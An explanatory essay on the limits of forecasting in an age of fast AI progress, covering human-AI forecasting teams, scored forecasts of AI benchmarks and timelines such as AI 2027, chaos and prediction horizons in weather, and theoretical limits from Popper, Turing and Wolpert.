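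In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament that people and computers could enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov thought they won because they managed their machines better, both in choosing what to examine and in comparing the programs' advice. In a similar event in 2014, teams of people and computers won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly.

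Chess programs have since become so strong that in ordinary timed games, a person who overrules a leading program usually chooses a worse move. Teams of people and programs now compete mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and the international federation permits computer help. The great majority of top-level correspondence games end in draws. Players can still choose openings that programs find difficult and decide where to spend computing time, but their opponents also use programs and make very few mistakes.

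The teams therefore kept some advantage for at least 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. People might also remain useful to AI forecasters for some time after the machines overtake them. We can't infer how long from chess, because AI forecasting may improve at a different rate. Chess also has no hidden information, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so it leaves out several ways a person could help an AI forecaster.

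### What people can add besides an opinion

People sometimes know things that aren't in a machine's data. If a company director has secretly decided to resign tomorrow, a machine might give her resignation a probability of 1%, while she can be nearly certain of it. A combined forecast should give her view almost all the weight on this question, even if it should give her none on oil prices, so the weights need to vary by question. But once she tells the machine her plans, it can make the forecast without her judgement.

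Anyone who wants a useful forecast also has to ask a useful question. Tournament scores don't measure this skill, because the organisers choose the questions. A family deciding whether to move house, for example, has to work out which future events would make them regret it. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. To help the family, these systems would still need to learn what the family cares about.

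Decisions often depend on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters. Yann Riviere, a human forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement also still has an edge on questions that take years to resolve, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

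People can also check the machine's work. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes AI forecasters that are sometimes too confident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make. They also can't read some web pages that people can. But a language model can do in half an hour research that would take this forecaster a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Checking all of that work thoroughly would use up most of the time saved.

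The formula also treats errors in either direction as equally bad. A bakery throws bread away when it forecasts too much demand and turns customers away when it forecasts too little. Suppose an AI's help made the bakery's forecasts more accurate and cut its waste, but also left the shelves empty more often. Whether that was an improvement would depend on what the owners valued.

### What a believer in merger could reply

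Someone who believes in merging with machines can fairly object that none of the people in these experiments had done so. They read text on a screen and then made a decision, often with a system they had never used before. Such brief use is little evidence of what people could do after long practice.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) gives this objection some support. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study gave people about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included groups that received feedback. On average, human–AI pairs in those groups outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.12 standard deviations, while pairs without feedback fell short by 0.17.

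The difference between pairs with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its answers. Pairs with both explanations and feedback came out ahead by 0.30, while pairs with explanations alone fell short by 0.31. The uncertainty ranges for pairs with feedback include zero, and no study had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people from task to task, people learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were when they had useful signals about its reliability. Agreeing with a better AI keeps people from making its answers worse, but it doesn't improve them.

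The formula treats the human as fixed, but a close merger, perhaps through a brain interface, could make the human part a better forecaster by sharing knowledge and reasons with it. Shared knowledge would also bring shared mistakes. Suppose merger reduces h from 2 to 1.1 while a stays at 1, and raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.95. The human part is now nearly twice as accurate, but because the correlation is above the limit of 0.91, the human part's separate opinion no longer deserves any positive weight.

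The merged person would still predict about as well as the machine, which may be all that someone hoping for foresight wants. But people can already get most of that benefit without merging if they are willing to defer to the machine. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, offers a forecast for a few dollars in about ten minutes, according to the Hindustan Times. Merging would have a clearer advantage if events moved too fast for anyone to read a forecast and act on it. It might also help people understand why the machine made a particular forecast, but experiments that score only the final probability can't measure that understanding.

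## How well forecasts have held up as AI progress sped up

If foresight fades gradually, as Hanson expected, and AI is speeding up change, then forecasts of AI may already be getting worse. To test this cleanly, researchers would ask similar forecasters the same kind of question every year, always about the same length of time ahead, and track their accuracy as change sped up. Nobody has done this for long enough. But several sets of AI forecasts can now be checked, and old forecasts of world politics show how accuracy falls over longer time horizons when change is slower.

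### Five, ten and 25 years ahead in world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s. In the early ones, accuracy declined as questions reached further ahead, up to five years, and experts had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue. A few questions ran much longer, until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The forecasters had predicted in 1988 and 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and in 1997 they had also predicted which countries' borders would change.

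The table compares their Brier scores with those of a rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to how often the event happened. The skill figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

| Subject | Years ahead | Forecasters' score | Rule's score | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | below 0 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
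| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Changed borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Changed borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Changed borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The rule is hard to beat because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known in 1997. The raw scores also overstate the loss of foresight. An event becomes harder to predict as its frequency approaches one half, and borders had changed in 10% of cases after five years and 23% after 25. The skill column adjusts for this, and skill still fell between ten and 25 years on both subjects.

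How far ahead forecasts remain useful depends on the uninformed guess they are compared with. Tetlock and colleagues projected that forecasts about borders would stop beating a constant guess of 50% just after 50 years. That guess is very easy to beat when events are rare, and compared with a stricter rule, the forecasters had little skill left at 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other forecasters on their own subject. On average, they gave a probability of 0.72 to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 0.09 to the others. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters.

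Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, and they scored better because no war came. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have had a worse mean score on those questions than the rest, 0.85 against 0.73.

### One year ahead in AI

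AI is a fast-moving subject. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When asked | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
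| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters missed the Cybench result by 20 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed it by 47. They also beat a no-change forecast on revenue, even though they underestimated it by almost half, but they did much worse than one on public concern. The survey slightly overstates their skill on two of the benchmarks, because some of them answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath. They were at a disadvantage on revenue because the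 survey's starting figure was several months old.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so their mean Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. With only three related questions, this could easily be bad luck.

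These forecasters were unusually confident in fast progress, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Panels with a wider range of views have more consistently underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33% in 2026 at the latest.

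The error looks smaller when counted in problems. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. But the institute's earlier work also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

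In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of those problems. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

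Even if the proof stands, it does not refute the forecast of a 60% chance by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year, and events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen. Others had expected such a proof much too soon. A review titled *2025 in AI predictions* lists one person who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2025. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by that year, which the review marks as mostly false.

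### Right about what, wrong about when

Many AI forecasts have predicted events correctly but got the dates wrong. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened earlier, in late 2022.

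In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, another of its writers, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also acknowledged that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a scenario contains 20 independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is only about 12%. It's more useful to compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario than to check whether every detail came true.

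The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the last nine months of 2025 contained about six months of the scenario's progress. The SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but the leading companies were closer together than predicted.

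The scenario's writers graded it themselves, and the total depends on choices they made. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally raises the average pace from 65% to 75%. The writers also had to choose which *AI 2027* curve to compare with progress on the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Progress on the 80% horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of one curve and 0.66 times the pace of another, which the writers had published with an error.

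At 65% of the predicted pace, the change from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. During 2025, the writers had already moved their own expected dates later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

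Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and called it "very unexpected". In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029. In November, all of the writers thought this was likely in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down.

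A revision this large within three months means that the August forecast was missing something important, though never revising would be worse. None of the predicted dates has passed yet, so nobody can score them. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, wrote that people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, from what the companies were already saying. Where he is right, the error was the forecasters' fault and not the result of forecasting becoming harder.

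METR's uncertainty about the rate of progress also leaves a wide range of dates. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Even if the rate then stayed constant, a milestone three years away at the historical rate would arrive in March 2029 at the slow end of that range and in November 2027 at the fast end.

### When forecasters disagree

In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. He found that the length of real tasks AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's curve predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, whereas real work is messy.

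Both accounts could be right, because they concern different companies. METR was estimating progress at Anthropic, which Naam mostly left out because the company had not released comparable data. Progress in building more capable models could also speed up before those models become much better at messy work. But the two accounts lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

Such disagreement is widespread. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert review, allows for anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration.

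Disagreement among forecasters guarantees some error. If half of a group gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, their average Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.41 whether or not the event happens. Someone who gave the midpoint of 0.5 would score 0.25. Even careful forecasters can disagree this much if they trust different evidence.

Results don't always settle the dispute either. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so their scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the 2030s. Epoch AI points out that someone who expects such machines later may expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast, but think those scores are weak evidence about such machines.

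### What no survey asked about

A survey only tests forecasts on questions that somebody thought to ask, so an event nobody imagined doesn't lower anyone's score, however much it changes the world. A written scenario reveals such gaps better because readers can compare the whole story with what happened. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was right about most things, according to Astral Codex Ten, but he predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen, which is the opposite error from failing to foresee an event.

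A possible example of an unlisted event came in December 2026. Zvi reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies and a group of large technology companies had issued statements about recent advances in cryptography and wanted everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Zvi was still waiting for more clarity, but he warned that AI would gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance".

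People had long expected someone to break today's codes eventually, mostly by using a quantum computer, so replacements already existed. If the advance turns out to be the work of AI, forecasters will have predicted the result but not its cause. A broad question about whether today's codes would remain safe would still have covered it.

### When the measure stops working

Some forecasts can never be judged right or wrong. The survey for 2025 also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the danger of AI persuasion, and the median forecast was a 40% chance. OpenAI removed the category, so the forecast can't be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, noted in a review of long-range forecasting that a quantity measured reliably when a forecast is made may not be measured reliably later.

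Fast AI progress makes it more likely that a forecast can't be checked. *AI 2027* includes a curve in which AI, by the end of 2026, succeeds 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. But METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Unless METR can build and test much longer tasks in time, nobody will know whether the prediction came true.

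Estimates of a forecast's starting point can also change. *AI 2027* predicted how much AI would speed up research on AI software. By early 2026 the graders had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the time they made the prediction. One of them said in a comment at Second Thoughts that the prediction scored low mainly because of this revision, and less because of the rate of improvement.

All this biases the record, because if the fastest-moving quantities exceed what their tests can measure, the forecasts that people can still score will be mostly about slower ones. Forecasters could then appear to stay accurate as progress sped up because their hardest questions could no longer be scored.

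### Vinge's dates and signs

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the period he gave has a little over four years left. He did not say how probable he thought arrival in that period was, so his forecast cannot be given a Brier score. Its 25-year range was also easier to hit than a single date. The forecast has already done better than Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

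Vinge also described signs that would show whether a singularity was coming. In 1998 he considered one especially telling: how engineers designed very large systems. He would bet against a singularity if they kept using deterministic methods, but thought one was probably coming if they turned to unpredictable, biological ones. In that case, such systems might be the most powerful ones within ten or fifteen years. He was right about the change and roughly right about its date, since engineers now train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and these networks became dominant in AI after 2012.

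Another sign was that leading research groups would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research gives this some support. He also expected lasting technological unemployment as machines took over increasingly high-level work. The evidence for this is weaker. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with a year's experience or less make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. Some forecasters on its panel blame AI and others blame the economy. Whatever the cause, fewer junior jobs at 15 companies would be far from lasting unemployment across a country.

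Vinge also described signs that there would be no singularity. In 1993 he wrote that, in that case, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work. The speed of individual processors did stall around 2005, but designers kept increasing total computing power by using many processors together. Vinge later suggested that software might be another obstacle if it improved only with the logarithm of hardware power, since each equal gain would require multiplying the hardware by the same factor again. He admitted that he had not said how to measure software quality, so this sign is difficult to check.

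Vinge expected the event that set off the singularity to surprise even the researchers involved. So far the surprises have been about how fast AI progresses. Many people now forecast when AI will automate its own research, so a complete surprise is less likely than he supposed.

His signs concern only the approach to a singularity. A wall across the future is compatible with perfect forecasts right up to the wall, so good scores in 2025 aren't evidence against it. Bad scores don't support it either, because Hanson's fog and the weak unpredictability claim also allow for errors. Progress slower than forecast fits More's argument about slow partners, but the forecaster could also have started with a wrong estimate. If progress is faster than forecast, foresight may be starting to fail, or experts may only be underestimating progress as they already did on older, easier tests.

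We learn more by comparing subjects. In world politics, forecasting skill fell much further on questions about borders than on questions about nuclear weapons. In 2025, people predicted research benchmarks well and public concern badly. Hanson's fog would be uneven in this way, at least before a singularity. The AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, a year in which METR thinks progress at one leading company doubled in speed. Those forecasts come due at the end of December. The questions that stayed the same will then allow a first comparison of one-year forecasts made before and during the acceleration.

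## Whether better forecasters gain on a world that changes faster

Even if AI has become harder to forecast, forecasters may also be improving. An augmented human or a machine might measure the present more accurately and so see further ahead. But similar minds would also work in laboratories, companies and armies, where they would speed up events. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much foresight a given gain in precision adds.

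### How small errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran part of a weather simulation by typing in numbers from an earlier printout. The computer had stored one of them as 0.506127, but the printout gave 0.506. The new weather followed the old at first. Lorenz recalled that the difference then doubled about every four days, until all resemblance disappeared in the second month. This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the whole outcome.

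If errors double every D years, the prediction horizon is

horizon = D × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

because the logarithm counts the doublings. Lorenz's rounding error was 0.000127. If an error of 1 makes the forecast worthless, that takes about 13 doublings, or 52 days at four days each, which fits what he remembered.

Suppose that errors in a forecast of society double every year, and that a forecaster can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one. Her forecasts reach that limit after 6.6 years, which is her horizon. If augmentation makes her initial error a thousand times smaller, her horizon in the same world grows to 16.6 years. But if events also run ten times faster, errors double every tenth of a year and her horizon is 1.7 years.

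Those 1.7 years contain as many events as 16.6 years used to, so she can foresee more events than before, but only a quarter as far ahead in calendar time. Lorrey's picture of a horizon that keeps receding is therefore right if distance is measured in events, but can be wrong if it is measured in years. The difference may not matter to a trader whose plans also run ten times faster, but it will matter to parents choosing a school, because a child still takes 18 years to grow up.

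To see 6.6 calendar years ahead in the faster world, she would have to make her initial error a billion billion times smaller than it was before augmentation. Each time the world doubles in speed, a forecaster must square the ratio of tolerable error to initial error to see equally far ahead. A ratio of 100 must rise to 10,000 after one doubling and 100 million after two.

The formula also assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some fluids small errors double faster than large ones, because small eddies change faster than large storms. *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz meant the phrase "the butterfly effect" to describe the resulting absolute limit on how far ahead anyone can predict such fluids.

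Suppose the last doubling before a forecast becomes useless takes one year, the doubling before it takes 0.8 years, the one before that 0.64 years, and so on. A forecaster whose error can double seven times sees 4.0 years ahead. One who is about a thousand times more precise, and whose error can therefore double 17 times, sees 4.9 years ahead. No forecaster can see more than five years ahead, however small the initial error.

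Nobody has measured a doubling time for politics or technology, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Researchers have measured it for the weather.

### Ten days of weather

The theory guarantees that predictability decays but, as Lorenz (1975) pointed out, it doesn't give the rate. According to Lorenz (1982), researchers usually estimate the rate by running a model from two similar states and measuring how far the runs diverge, which is the error a forecaster would make by mistaking one state for the other.

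Meteorologists often put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in the report's model doubled every five days, so an error would grow about sevenfold in two weeks.

In 2019 Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that useful forecasts of large weather systems reached about ten days ahead, up from seven days three decades earlier. They ran a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) several times, with starting errors a tenth of the usual size. The runs began almost identically but gave very different forecasts for the fifteenth day. One predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned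 out normal or slightly warm. They concluded that cutting starting errors to a tenth would add at most five days. By the formula, that is at most about a day and a half for each doubling of precision.

Extending weather forecasts by three days in 30 years is a valuable gain, but it is small compared with the growth in computing power over the same period. Weather is also close to the best case for forecasters, because the atmosphere doesn't change faster when they get better computers.

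According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the centre's AI system makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than those of its physics-based model for most weather variables. For rain and snow, the improvement provides up to a day of extra warning.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such success in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The records used to train these models leave out the smallest and fastest air motions, so the models learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) likewise found that four recent AI models miss much of that rapid early growth.

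Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested their explanation on four versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI model. The version that forecasts in one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that uses one-hour steps, errors grew more like those in the real atmosphere, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also reuses its own output as input 24 times as often, which may explain part of the drop. But the researchers found a similar trade-off in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, where they controlled exactly what data each AI model received.

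A forecaster can sometimes predict further ahead by ignoring detail. Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but AI weather models use about 40 years. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, so it applied only to that method. People who announce limits on superhuman forecasters could easily make the same mistake of treating one method's limit as a limit on all forecasting. However, AI weather models have done badly on extremes with no precedent in their records, and a world after a singularity might have few precedents of any kind.

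The limit on weather forecasting may be longer than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020, using the weather that later occurred, until the AI model GraphCast reproduced that weather as closely as possible. This reduced errors at ten days by 86%. In 61 forecasts that they adjusted more precisely, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, errors at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Still, each adjusted start had to reproduce a long sequence of later weather, in the longest cases 128 successive states of the atmosphere from only two. That would be hard to do by accident if starting conditions stopped mattering after two weeks. Durran and Gingrich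 (2014) suggested that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest scales. If so, better measurements could still improve forecasts considerably.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Weather forecasters at least don't have to allow for storms that invent something. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that discoveries make history unpredictable:

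1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Step 2 rests on the idea that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper held that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Greater intelligence would not remove this limit, because a superintelligence that could write down next year's theory would already have it.

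The usual reply is that people can predict a discovery's broad effects without knowing its content. Nobody in 1980 could have described the solar panels of 2020, but the price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% for each doubling of total production, so anyone who trusted that trend could have predicted cheap solar power. Popper allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can predict anything important about history.

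The reply works best when many different discoveries would have much the same effect. Engineers could make solar panels cheaper in hundreds of ways, and it hardly matters which ones worked. The reply works badly when the outcome depends on a single discovery. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Five years later, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and seven years after that, atomic bombs destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody could have predicted this from the trend in the number of physics papers. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, so someone did foresee the effect without knowing the discovery behind it, but a reader in 1914 had little reason to believe Wells over other novelists.

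Popper's argument matters more as discoveries speed up. If a decade brought as many discoveries as a century does now, a ten-year forecast would have to allow for a century's worth of unknown science. The forecaster's intelligence would help only a little, because equally intelligent minds would be making the discoveries.

### Processes with no shortcut

A forecaster might know every relevant law and fact and still be unable to work out what follows. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor cannot exist. Problems that no program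 can solve in every case are called undecidable.

A computationally irreducible process, in Wolfram's sense, has a definite outcome, but there is no shortcut to finding it. His favourite example is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. When the row starts with a single black cell, the centre cell's successive colours soon look random, and Wolfram conjectured that finding the millionth takes about as much work as running the rule. Yet about half of the colours computed so far for that cell are black, so the overall proportion is easy to estimate even if there is no shortcut to finding the colour at a particular step.

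A forecaster can also get ahead of an irreducible process by running a copy of it faster. If her computer is ten times as fast as the process, after one hour she has calculated ten hours of it and has nine hours' warning. If the process moves to computers as fast as hers, she has no warning. Added intelligence can therefore fail to improve foresight if it speeds up the world as much as the forecaster. A civilisation that runs on its best computers has no faster computer on which to simulate itself in full.

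Turing's theorem and Rice's theorem leave room for analysing particular programs, and programmers regularly prove that a given program will stop. Turing's theorem therefore doesn't show that advanced minds are unpredictable, though people often cite it as if it did. Similarly, most experts believe that no fast method can find the shortest route through every set of points, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip-manufacturing problem and proved that no route was shorter.

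The theorems don't show that hard cases are rare, either. Encryption, for example, is designed to make almost every message unreadable without the key. How common hard cases are in a future world may depend on whether the minds in it want others to predict them.

### Forecasters who forecast each other

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert published a limit that holds even for forecasters with unlimited computing power. He defined an "inference device" as anything someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question. The limit concerns two such devices, A and B, where the way one is set up doesn't restrict how the other can be set up.

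1. Set up A to answer "Will B's answer be yes?" If A is right, the two answers match.
2. Set up B to answer "Will A's answer be no?" If B is right, the two answers differ.
3. The answers cannot both match and differ, so A or B is wrong.

Two such devices therefore can't each predict the other correctly under every set-up. The proof closely resembles Turing's, with B as the contrary program. It doesn't depend on chaos, memory or speed, so less chaos, more memory or faster computation wouldn't remove the limit.

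The theorem still allows a lot of successful prediction. Suppose a separate coin toss for each device decides whether it has to match the other's answer or reverse it. Half the time their tasks are compatible and both can be right. The other half, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy can reach 75%, but if one is always right, the other is right only half the time.

In this game, if one side has perfect foresight, the other has no predictive skill. A superintelligence might predict an unaugmented person very well, since the person can't predict it in return. Two equally matched superintelligences with opposing aims would predict each other much less well, and making both more intelligent would not help.

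Financial markets show the same effect among people. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trader correctly works out that it will be worth $110 tomorrow. She and other traders who have reached the same conclusion buy it, and the price rises to nearly $110 today. She was right about the value, but little of the $10 rise is left to predict. The economist Paul Samuelson proved a version of this in 1965. If traders already use everything they know, only news they can't predict can change the price.

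David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) measured how fast such opportunities disappear. They examined 97 signals that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on the signals were 26% lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. They attributed the further drop to investors who had learned from the studies.

The opportunities never disappear completely. As Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980, if prices already contained all information, nobody would pay to collect any. The best-informed traders can therefore keep a small advantage, but only if they continue to improve.

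Outsiders can still gain from this contest. As traders get better at valuing companies, share prices become better forecasts of how those companies will do, and anyone can look up a price. Traders can also predict the size of tomorrow's price changes much better than their direction, because knowing that prices will move a lot doesn't tell anyone whether to buy or sell. Intelligence removes the predictable patterns that someone can profit from, but may leave others in place.

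### Making the future easier to predict

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, while automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators then introduced rules that pause trading in a share after a sharp move. The rules made it harder for prices to fall as far in another crash, although regulators still could not predict when one would happen.

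Control of this kind is the main reason to expect intelligence to make the world more predictable. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk around 1950 in which von Neumann hoped to predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. If a tiny push can change next month's weather, the right one might improve it. This hasn't worked, partly because finding the right push requires forecasting the weather that far ahead, which sensitive dependence rules out.

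Controlling a system through repeated correction takes much less foresight than predicting its behavior far ahead. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how frequent measurements and small, well-timed pushes can hold a chaotic system near a regular pattern. Similarly, a working thermostat lets anyone forecast a room's temperature on a particular day next January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature outdoors that day.

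Suppose again that deviations from the plan double every year, but that a controller corrects them every six months. A deviation then grows by no more than 41% before she corrects it, so a forecaster can rely on the plan for as long as the corrections continue. The formula for the horizon now gives the longest she can wait between corrections. If she can tolerate a deviation growing a hundredfold, she can wait 6.6 years, or eight months if events run ten times faster.

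If the world changes ten times faster, a forecaster who only watches needs a billion billion times more precision to predict as far ahead as before, while a controller only has to measure and react ten times faster. Faster thinking directly helps the controller, provided that she has the power to make the corrections and doesn't have to wait for slower people or machines.

Plans and commitments also make the future easier to predict. A passenger can predict tomorrow's 8:15 train without any theory of railways, because the company has published a timetable and wants people to rely on it. Drivers want other drivers to know which side of the road they will use. The contradiction in Wolpert's proof arises only because one device has to match the other's answer while the other has to differ. Agents who gain from cooperating have no reason to set each other that task. Machines might be able to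 prove what they will do by letting others inspect their programs, which people can't do with their brains, though opposing armies would have good reasons to refuse.

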